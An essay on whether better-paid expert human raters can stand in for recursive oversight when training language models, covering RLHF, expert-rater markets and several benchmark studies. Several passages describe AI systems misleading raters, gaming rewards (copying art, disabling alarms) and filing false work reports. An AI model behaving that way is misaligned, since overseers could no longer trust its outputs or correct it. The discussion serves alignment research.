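# Whether better human raters can replace recursive oversight for current AI models

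## How human judgements train a model, and the two positions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and then learn to give the kind of answer people want. Much of the second stage relies on human judgement. A developer pays raters to judge which of the model's outputs are better, then trains the model to produce more of what they favoured. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

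The method depends on raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as models take on more difficult work. One response is to keep direct human feedback, in which people judge outputs without AI assistance, and pay for better judging. Another is to use AI systems in the judging.

### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the loop in three steps, for a model that summarises Reddit posts. The researchers started with a model that had already learned to summarise by imitating examples. First, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, and showed them in pairs to raters, who picked the better of each pair. Second, they trained another model, called a reward model, to predict which summary the raters would pick. Third, they used reinforcement learning, in which the summarising model writes a summary,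 the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summarising model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A developer can then repeat the steps with new summaries from the improved model.

A simple formula turns comparisons into scores. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, for a prompt $x$ and two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$,

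$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The formula has no term for whether an output is correct. If raters pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 73 times in 100, a reward model that fits their choices will score the wrong answer one point higher, and training will push the language model towards similar answers.

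Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the reward should reflect human preferences while requiring as few human judgements as possible. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained two small models, one to write short stories and one to plan alignment experiments, and used a stronger model as a stand-in for the human expert. When the stand-in scored every output itself, training took roughly 100,000 judgements, more than a handful of senior researchers could make carefully.

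### True quality, the rater's verdict and the reward

The loop therefore involves three quantities, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is true quality, meaning what the developer wants, such as a correct program. The second is what human raters say about the output, usually working alone and under time pressure. The third is the score the model receives in training, which is a rough approximation of the raters' judgements.

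Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how much the training reward, the raters' verdicts and true correctness can differ. A program counted as truly correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average, which people had written without a time limit. The raters were students with programming experience who had ten minutes per program. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. To match that habit, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This crude reward modelled the raters fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the raters' correlation with one another (0.63). The correlation between their verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

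That leaves two gaps, with different remedies. The first is between the reward and the rater's judgement. When a developer optimises hard against a reward model, the score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. Ye and Benton found the same pattern in the expert's score when they trained against a weak grader with no corrections. Even the best checkpoint captured only 8% of the available improvement in the story task and 39% in the research task.

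More human judgement can close this gap. Ye and Benton repeatedly collected new judgements from their expert and retrained the grader on them. They recovered the whole improvement with a third of the expert judgements in the story task and a tenth in the research task. But they measured success by the expert's own score, so their result bears on how many judgements a developer needs to imitate a good judge, and leaves open whether the judge is right.

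The gap between the rater and the truth is harder to close. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't help, because a reward model that imitates the raters perfectly also imitates their blind spots. Better raters might close it. Wen and colleagues say that developers typically establish true quality, as they define it, with expert raters who have no time limit and are too expensive for large-scale training. On that description, improving the raters means paying for more of this expert judgement, which works as long as experts with unlimited time can still establish the truth.

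### What the model knows and the rater does not

Rater error is too broad a measure of the problem, since a rater and a model can both be wrong about the same thing. Safety researchers worry about a narrower case. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. They class this as misalignment. They call harm that a system causes unknowingly a mistake, and they expect ordinary testing to deal with much of this harm. They use "know" very broadly, to include even a bias that a model has picked up in training and applies by something like instinct.

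The rater gap is the difference between what a model can tell about the quality of its output and what the rater can establish with the time and tools allowed. Informed oversight is the requirement that this gap be zero where it matters, so that the overseer can find out everything the model knows about how good its output is. The term comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who posed the problem in 2016. In his early example, a developer trains a model to make original art. If the model can tell original work from plagiarism but the overseer can't, copying earns the same reward as creating. In a later example with higher stakes, someone trains a system to defend a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack is visible, which means the system could also earn the reward by disabling the alarms.

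A rater can be cleverer than the model and still not meet the requirement. Suppose a model solves a hard Sudoku that has many solutions, then shows only some of the squares. The partial grid is good if it extends to a full solution. A rater who is better at Sudoku may still be unable to tell whether it does, because the solutions the rater finds will mostly be different ones. The model has information from producing the answer that the rater has to reconstruct. This matters for any plan that relies on hiring experts, because an expert in the subject may not know how a particular output was produced.

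Christiano argued that raters would give up too much by marking down whatever they don't understand. Some actions work for reasons that are hard to explain, and a developer who forbids them ends up with a weaker system than a competitor who doesn't. Actions also don't divide neatly into understood and not understood, since nearly every action has some consequences that the rater can foresee and others that the rater can't. Asking the model to explain itself only partly helps, because a rater often needs to hear why an output is bad, and a model rewarded for approval has no incentive to explain that.

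### Recursive oversight in outline

Recursive oversight is a family of schemes in which AI systems help people judge and train stronger AI systems, which then help with the next round. It is part of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists three such schemes among the major proposals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The developer then trains the next model to match the combined result. In recursive reward modelling, developers use human feedback to train assistants that help people evaluate outputs, then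 use those assisted evaluations to train a more capable model. In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that competition brings out information that a weaker judge would otherwise miss (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026).

### The two positions

Jan Leike, who had worked on these methods at OpenAI, stated the core of both positions in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He listed some questions that developers need answered, such as which of two responses is better or whether a statement is true. He said these are mostly easy enough for now that developers can pay people to answer them, but that this would eventually change.

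The practical position starts from Leike's view that people hired to judge responses from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were any good. Where they can't, the cause may be how the developer has set up the work, and the developer can try four things. It can hire people who know the subject. It can give them hours instead of minutes, which is affordable if training needs only a modest number of good judgements. It can have experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, so that their standards are applied to outputs they never see. And it can check a random sample carefully instead of checking everything in haste. These are ordinary management measures, and a developer can start on them before research on debate or amplification matures.

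This combined position is inferred from how companies appear to work, and no named author here defends the four measures as a complete substitute for recursive oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the inference some support, reporting no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is weak evidence, because companies don't document everything they do, and a lack of documented cases doesn't show that they considered these protocols and decided against them. The closest thing to a statement of the position is a secondhand account in a forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. It describes a "default view" among researchers that the number of human judgements is no great worry, since a few thousand seem roughly good enough in practice. The same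 view treats scalable oversight as the one useful line of research left on specifying what a model should aim at, so the researchers who hold it are confident about the quantity of feedback but doubt its quality.

The opposing argument concerns fixed raters, whose ability and tools stay the same while the model improves. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens. They therefore don't plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. Leike drew evidence from experiments in which a small model supervised a larger one. When the task was predicting preferences, the larger model ended up little better than the small one. He took this as some sign that RLHF won't scale, but warned that people differ from small models and that the comparison is an analogy.

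The two positions are closer on today's chatbots than their labels suggest. Neither Leike nor Shah and colleagues say that human raters are already useless, and a defender of better raters can accept that they may eventually fall short. The two sides disagree about how much each improvement extends the range of outputs people can judge, and about what happens to outputs beyond that range. A developer who trains only on outputs that people can judge is betting that the model will also behave well on the rest. Leike treats that kind of generalisation as a separate research direction and says the experiment is worth running.

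It also matters why a rater falls short. Ye and Benton point out that much of the research on scalable oversight assumes that outputs are too difficult for any human to judge. They study a different situation, where an expert could judge any one output but can't judge them all. Money and time help directly when there are too many outputs. When the outputs are too difficult, money and time may only let the rater spend longer on something they still can't assess.

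### Three meanings of "suffice"

Whether better raters suffice depends on the job, and people who argue about it often have different jobs in mind.

The lowest standard is a useful product, which requires outputs that are good on average. An occasional error that the raters miss does little harm. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* explains that good average performance is also enough for safety when no single decision matters much and the developer can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens.

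A stricter standard requires the model to report honestly on its work. A coding system that reports fixing a bug should have fixed it, and a research assistant should disclose any analysis it skipped. Good average quality doesn't guarantee this. If raters approve the false reports they fail to catch, training rewards the kinds of false report that raters miss. Meeting this standard takes informed oversight of at least what the model did and how well it went.

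Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, shows how a method could pass the first test and fail this one. She imagines a far more capable model, trained largely on human feedback, at a company that takes only simple precautions. The first precaution on her list is better feedback, from more thoughtful and informed people who think for longer. She expects the precautions together to remove the great majority of everyday safety problems, from prejudiced speech to the accidental deletion of a codebase. She doesn't expect them to remove the incentive to fool the raters, because the model would still gain by manipulating more thoughtful people. Cotra is reasoning about a hypothetical system, not measuring a current one, but she assumes much of the improvement that supporters of the practical position want and still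 finds a problem.

The highest standard is to exclude rare serious harm, such as a hidden vulnerability in code that runs a power grid. Averages are almost no evidence that this standard has been met. Suppose that one output in 100,000 is disastrous and that experts check 1,000 random outputs without error. The chance that their sample includes a disastrous output is about 1%, so raters can judge everything they see correctly and still fail this standard.

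## Hiring experts as raters

The most direct way to improve on ordinary raters is to hire people who know the subject. Developers already do this on a large scale, usually through companies that recruit professionals and manage their work.

### The market in 2026

The best documented of these companies is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The Swedish business site Dagens PS later reported that Mercor's network had over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, citing its chief executive, Brendan Foody. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Foody told CNN's Gold that demand at Mercor is highest for software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Mercor also recruits poets, astronomers and wine hobbyists.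 PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

An AI system interviews applicants by video and tailors the conversation to their field (Fortune, 2026). A small percentage must also share their screens to show their work. This kind of interview can establish that someone probably has the expertise they claim, but it is weaker evidence that they are good at finding faults in a model's output, which is a separate skill.

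Mercor's *Healthcare Workflow Experts (Clinical, Revenue Cycle, and Payer Systems)*, a job listing, shows what the work involves. A health professional writes up a case from their own practice and a reference answer for grading the model's attempt. They grade clinical reasoning, for example by checking whether a guideline applies to the patient. They also flag advice that is defensible by the textbook but wrong for the patient, perhaps because the patient has other illnesses or the clinic can't provide the treatment. A rater with no medical training would probably approve such advice.

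The cases need to be hard enough that the model gets them wrong, since it learns little from questions it already answers well. Experts also write the grading criteria, a task that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens to designing the bar exam. Gold says that experts at Mercor consult others in their field before writing the criteria.

Pay varies widely. The table combines rates from PYMNTS, Dagens PS and CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*.

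| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry specialists | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Physicians | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers in Mercor's general listings | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalists who check AI search results | $50 | CBS News |
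| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |

Few AI trainers earn the top rates. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites figures from the hiring company Deel in which 6% of AI trainers earn more than $100 an hour and 30% earn between $15 and $20. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $50 in December 2026.

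Mercor's own averages for hourly pay need some caution. Dagens PS found $111 on the company's page for experts, while Foody put the figure nearer $125. Fortune had reported $86 in January 2026, and Mercor's homepage showed $91 late in the year. These numbers may cover different groups of contractors, and Mercor publishes them partly to attract applicants. Foody also says that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. That claim appeals to applicants, clients and investors. It also describes only one company's capacity, so it may be weak evidence of how many suitable experts exist.

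Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At $100 an hour, that buys about 40,000 hours of work daily. Split among the 30,000 contractors in the same article, it comes to about $133 each, or less than an hour and a half of work. The average contractor therefore works far less than full time, and spends much of that time writing material rather than judging outputs.

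### What subject knowledge adds

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an early measure of how much expertise helps. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

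That is a strong case for hiring experts as raters in these subjects. The outsiders had time, ability and a search engine, but scored just nine points above chance. Picking the right answer out of four is also fairly close to a rater's job, though a real output may be long and only partly wrong.

GPQA shows how far specialists were ahead of other people, but it is no longer evidence that they are ahead of the models they would be judging. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and later models have passed the experts.

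*EuroExec* is more useful for that comparison because it used 2026 models on work without a single right answer. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 professionals through CV screening and individual interviews. They wrote 413 questions based on business cases they had worked on in Europe, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer must do. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose among three growth plans without taking on too much debt, and wants a one-page memo for the board.

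Six models answered every question, from a single prompt and without tools. Two experts in the field then graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They used three instruments:

- a score from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities: domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality
- the question's own checklist, with each item marked as a hit, a partial hit or a miss
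- a ranking of all the answers from best to worst

Each expert spent around five hours grading each question, for a total of more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the task if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. The strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%.

The experts gave their lowest marks for reasoning and tended to rate communication and local fit higher, which suggests that experts may be able to see past fluent writing. But Arnal and colleagues had no comparison group of non-experts, so the study can't show how many of these faults a careful layperson would also have caught.

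For 33 of the questions, the expert who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside the models' answers. The human answers solved 92.4% of the tasks. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of them, well below its score on the full set. The graders ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

The study's design partly explains the size of that lead. The people who wrote the answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. The process also favoured questions on which AI did badly, because the writers had to keep revising a question or its checklist until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements. This took about 30 attempts on average. On the five general qualities, where knowing the checklist helps less, the human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5's averaged 4.04. Still, the graders strongly preferred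 the human answers, which suggests that in mid-2026 experienced managers could find real shortfalls in the best models' business advice.

### Disagreement among experts

The experts in EuroExec often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people put items in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. For the experts' direct rankings, tau was 0.34. In a ranking without ties, that means two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher when the ranking came from the checklist (0.43). Each expert's three rankings matched one another much better (0.67 to 0.77), so the experts were mostly applying consistent standards that differed from one expert to another.

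The experts' scores could differ widely, as they did for the grocery memo. One expert gave it 5 for domain knowledge, practicality and communication, 4 for local fit and 2 for reasoning, an average of 4.2. The other expert's scores averaged 1.8. Yet they nearly agreed on the checklist. One found that the memo met two of the eight requirements, and the other found that it met one and a half. A developer who had hired only the first expert and asked for an overall impression would have rewarded an answer that missed most of what the question's author wanted.

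How much this matters depends on why experts disagree. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 67% implies that $p$ is about 0.79. The majority view of three such experts would be right about 89% of the time, and that of five about 93%. On this model, disagreement mostly adds expense, because the developer can compensate for it by hiring more raters or collecting more comparisons. Training a reward model on thousands of judgements has a similar effect, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

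The results in EuroExec fit this picture quite well for comparing models. About 150 questions were enough to separate each model from the next-ranked one with high statistical confidence. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced the same ranking, apart from some confusion among the harsh graders over which of the top two models was better.

However, it is generous to assume that experts err independently, because experts in a field share textbooks, habits and fashions. If they all miss the same kind of fault, adding more of them won't help catch it. The shared mistake would even make the agreement statistics look better, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of shared errors, which matter most to the argument over fixed raters. Finding these errors takes an outside check, such as a laboratory result, a patient's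 later diagnosis or a full set of tests for a program.

Raters also sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and grading criteria meant to make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that this was difficult because people find different things funny, and that it needed experts who understood humour in different places. Averaging such judgements gives the model a compromise that may not suit anyone in particular.

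### Secret use of AI, and the supply of specialists

A developer who pays for expert judgement may get AI-generated critiques instead. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique a model's output. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company has caught some contractors doing this, but she did not say how many. Contractors have a clear incentive to do it when a task is tedious and a chatbot can produce a plausible critique in seconds.

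When an expert rater uses an AI model to do the grading, the developer pays an expert's rate for a grader that it didn't choose and hasn't tested. If that model is similar to the one in training, the two may well share blind spots, and there is no human judgement to catch the resulting errors.

Comparing raters with one another is a poor way to detect AI use. In EuroExec, an AI judge's rankings matched individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings matched one another, so a contractor who pasted in AI verdicts might look like one of the most reliable raters. Strict enforcement can also penalize honest workers. Dagens PS reports a complaint from someone who says a company closed their account over cheating accusations they deny, leaving $3,000 of work unpaid.

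The supply of specialists is another constraint. Good pay can attract more doctors. Arshom Foroutan, a physician who works for Mercor, says the hourly rate matches his medical pay. But higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people who understand a narrow research field, and those people are needed most where models are strongest. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. The latest version of ChatGPT then produces the answer in half an hour, according to Dagens PS. Checking the solutions, like writing the problems, requires people from the same small group.

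Each new model also requires more expert grading. Arnal and colleagues note that adding new models to their comparison becomes harder as they lose access to the original graders. New graders would produce somewhat different numbers, which the researchers would have to reconcile with the old ones. Training has a similar problem, because judgements about last year's outputs don't cover the new kinds of mistake that a better model makes.

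### When the model outperforms the expert

In some fields, models now do better than the professionals who might rate them, and the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI assembled 5,000 health conversations and had 262 physicians write criteria for grading a model's replies. They also had physicians write their own replies. Physicians who worked without AI scored well below the models. When given model replies to start from, physicians improved on those from OpenAI's September 2024 models but did not measurably improve on those from its April 2025 models.

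The experiment is a limited test of physicians. Writing a long, complete reply to a chatbot user isn't normal medical work, and an AI grader applied the criteria, so a physician who wrote a short, sensible reply could lose points for leaving things out. The newer models also still had faults, since the best of them earned about 60% of the available points on the full benchmark, under criteria that other physicians had written. One possible explanation is that a physician who writes down in advance what a reply must contain will catch omissions that a colleague misses when reading a fluent reply. If so, how a developer uses its experts could matter as much as which experts it hires.

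A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 found a larger difference. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Specialists might have done better on cases in their own fields, but a developer would first have to know which specialist each case required.

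These physicians may still be able to judge the system's diagnoses, because judging an answer often means checking one possibility against the facts rather than searching through many. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise at once that it explains every symptom, or that one test result rules it out. Alice Chiao, the emergency physician in Gold's report, says that the models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of, and that she still catches replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

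Two rates describe how well a rater judges outputs. The correct-approval rate, *t*, is the share of correct outputs the rater approves, and the false-approval rate, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs the rater approves. Neither is the same as the rater's own score on the task.

Take 100 hard cases, of which a system diagnoses 83 correctly and a physician would have solved only 36. The values of *t* and *f* are invented for illustration. If the physician approves 90% of the system's correct diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones, about 75 correct and 5 wrong diagnoses get through, so 94% of the approved diagnoses are correct. The physician has removed most of the system's errors despite being a much weaker diagnostician. If the physician instead approves 90% of the wrong diagnoses as well, 83% of the approved diagnoses are correct, the same as without review.

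The physician could also approve only the diagnoses they would have reached themselves. That would keep *f* low, but at most 36 of the 83 correct diagnoses would pass. Training on those verdicts would teach the system to imitate a worse doctor. Christiano saw the same problem with marking down whatever a rater doesn't understand.

The practical position therefore depends on experts who rarely approve the mistakes that the model still makes, even if they don't outperform it. HealthBench's writing experiment and Microsoft's diagnosis study both measured how well physicians produce answers, not how often they approve wrong ones. To measure that false-approval rate, researchers would have to show physicians both right and wrong diagnoses from a strong system, drawn from cases where the true diagnosis had already been confirmed, and count how many of the wrong ones they approved.

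The rate will also vary by type of mistake. Experts are well placed to catch a fault that shows in the output and conflicts with something they know, such as recommending a drug that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Omissions are harder to catch because the rater has to think of what is missing. Expertise helps least when the fault lies in how the model produced the output. A cardiologist can tell whether a summary of the research on a heart drug sounds right, but may not be able to tell from the summary alone whether the model read the trials it cites.

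## Spending more time on fewer outputs

A developer that has hired good experts must still decide how long they spend on each output. Suppose it can afford 10,000 expert hours, which would cost $1.11 million at $111 an hour, the average on Mercor's page for experts. The experts could review many outputs briefly or fewer outputs at length.

| Time per judgement | Number of judgements | Cost of each |
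|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60,000 | $18.50 |
| 8 hours | 1,250 | $888 |
| 27 hours | about 370 | about $3,000 |

In ten minutes, an expert can read a short answer and check a fact or two. In eight hours, they can rerun an analysis or read the studies the answer cites. Twenty-seven hours might be enough to redo several days' work from scratch, which matters more as models take on longer tasks. But spending more time on one output leaves less for the others. If a model produces a million outputs and experts have 10,000 hours to judge them, they can cover 6% at ten minutes each but only 0.125% at eight hours each.

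Whether raters should spend longer on each output depends on how much more they would notice, and on what the developer can do about the outputs that nobody checks.

### Oversight as a question of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that oversight is mostly a question of how many resources a developer can spend on checking each action. He focuses on the case that Ye and Benton later studied, in which people could eventually understand any one action but don't have the resources to investigate them all. The developer therefore has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault it can find. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one people tend to imagine when they discuss scalable oversight, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human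 could understand.

He accepts that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, because investigating one would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape an investigation on a practical budget, but implausible that it would escape one that used the project's entire budget.

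"Understand" has a fairly modest meaning here. In an example from the discussion below the post, an AI fixes a bug and submits the new code for review. The reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether it adds a vulnerability, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. The reviewer can also read the record of what the AI did and which tests it ran.

The argument helps the practical position, because if some faults go unnoticed only because checking is expensive, a developer can find them by spending more. But Shlegeris presents it as a reason to develop scalable oversight, which would get the same quality of judgement from less human time. Someone who agrees with him about cost could still conclude that money is better spent on AI help than on more expert hours.

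His view that people could eventually understand most actions is also a judgement about plausibility, and he offers no measurements to support it. He asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it, such as when people audit code for backdoors. That relationship probably varies a lot between tasks. On GPQA, for example, ample time helped skilled people from outside the field only a little, and extra time helps most when people already know what to look for.

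### Throughput and latency

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways good oversight can still fall short. Its throughput can be too low, meaning the budget covers too few judgements, or its latency can be too high, meaning the judgements arrive too late.

Hiring more experts increases throughput. Fifty experts need 25 working days to make 1,250 eight-hour judgements, and 100 experts need half as long. But each judgement still takes eight hours unless several experts can divide the work on a single output. If a reviewer has to approve a risky action before an AI agent takes it, the agent has to wait that long.

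Latency also matters in training, because the model keeps changing while the experts work. Ye and Benton's experiments illustrate this problem. A stronger model played the expert and gave several rounds of feedback on short stories, and they then used the grader from each round to train a fresh copy of the story model. Graders from the second and third rounds produced the full improvement, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from judgements of the untrained model's stories, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better.

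A developer therefore has to collect its careful judgements over several rounds of training, rather than all at the start, and wait for the experts each time. With four rounds, judgements that take eight hours each add at least four working days to a training run, which most developers could probably tolerate. Judgements that take 27 hours each add nearly three working weeks.

### Whether larger models need fewer judgements

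Shlegeris suggests that developers may eventually train powerful models on far fewer and far more expensive judgements than they use now. This would make sense if larger models learn more from each example.

There is good evidence that they do in mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. They found that a model's error rate $L$ falls with the amount of training data $D$ roughly as

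$$\log L = -k \log D + E$$

where $E$ is a constant for each model and $k$ measures how efficiently it learns. Halving the error takes $2^{1/k}$ times as much data. If $k$ is 0.1, that means about 1,000 times as much, and if $k$ is 0.2, only 32 times as much. (These two values are invented to show how much $k$ matters.) Larger models had a higher $k$, although the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

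*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar advantage at a larger scale. A model with a trillion parameters scored 89% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 3,600 training steps, while one with 104 billion scored 72% after 5,200. Part of that difference may be because larger models usually know more before this kind of training begins.

These experiments support Shlegeris's suggestion only indirectly, because a program checked the answers instead of a person. Tan and colleagues could also reuse each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss, since a known answer can be used to mark any number of new attempts. An expert's verdict on one output can't be reused this way. Experts can cover more outputs in the same time if they produce something that applies to many of them, such as a reference answer.

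Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested the tradeoff between price and quality more directly in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions, using correct labels priced at $1 each and less reliable labels, from a small model, priced at 10 cents each. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. With $256 to $512, training on many cheap labels and then on some correct ones worked best. From $1,024 upwards, buying only correct labels worked best.

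Mallen and Belrose report weak evidence that larger models need fewer correct labels. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge about a set of exam questions, but this was not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their results suggest that a developer with 10,000 expert hours should spend some of them on quick judgements for early training and save the rest for longer judgements later. However, their expensive labels were correct by construction, so the experiment only shows how to divide a budget when spending more produces correct labels. Whether it does so for the hardest outputs is still in dispute.

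### Learning from an expert's written comments

An expert who studies an output for eight hours learns much more than a single score can convey. Ye and Benton therefore had their stand-in expert score each output and write a detailed critique of it, and tried two ways of passing its judgement to a cheaper grader.

One method was to add a rubric or a few examples of the expert's grading to the grader's instructions. In the story task, this achieved up to 35% of the available improvement with about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of what full expert grading required. In the research task, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, the grader also achieved about 35% with this guidance, using a thirtieth of the judgements required for full expert grading, but this was no better than its result without guidance. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions.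 This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two tasks, with only one or two training runs per method.

The other way, training the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques, worked much better. It recovered the whole improvement in both tasks. In the story task, it still captured about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgements than full expert grading.

The written comments made a large difference. A story grader that learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had learned from as many judgements as the most successful grader. A grader trained on comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

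Even with these savings, long judgements are expensive. The research task still needed roughly 10,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, they take about 1,700 hours and cost $185,000, well within the example budget. At eight hours each, they take 80,000 hours and cost $8.9 million.

A human expert might also be harder to learn from than the Claude Opus models that served as experts in these experiments. Those models can write thousands of critiques in a consistent format without getting tired. In the Haiku task, the expert and the grader came from the same developer, which may have made the expert easier for the grader to imitate. The expert was also more capable than the model it was judging, so the experiments can't show whether more time would help an expert who is less capable than the model.

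### From easy tasks to hard ones

In training, sampling works because a reward model extends the experts' judgements to outputs they never see. This is fairly safe when the new outputs resemble the ones the experts judged. It is riskier when experts can judge only the easier tasks and the developer hopes that what the model learns from those will carry over to tasks nobody can judge well.

In an encouraging early study, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, then divided each benchmark into ten levels. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.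 Models improved most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, until some did worse than they had before training.

Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people. Their results are therefore an imperfect guide to oversight, where the relevant gap is between outputs people can and can't judge.

Studies of reinforcement learning disagree about which problems are most useful. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on primary-school maths. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by 3 to 15. Their method learns from differences between several attempts at the same problem, so a model stops learning from an easy problem once it solves it every time. In *POPE* (2026),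 adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard ones alone.

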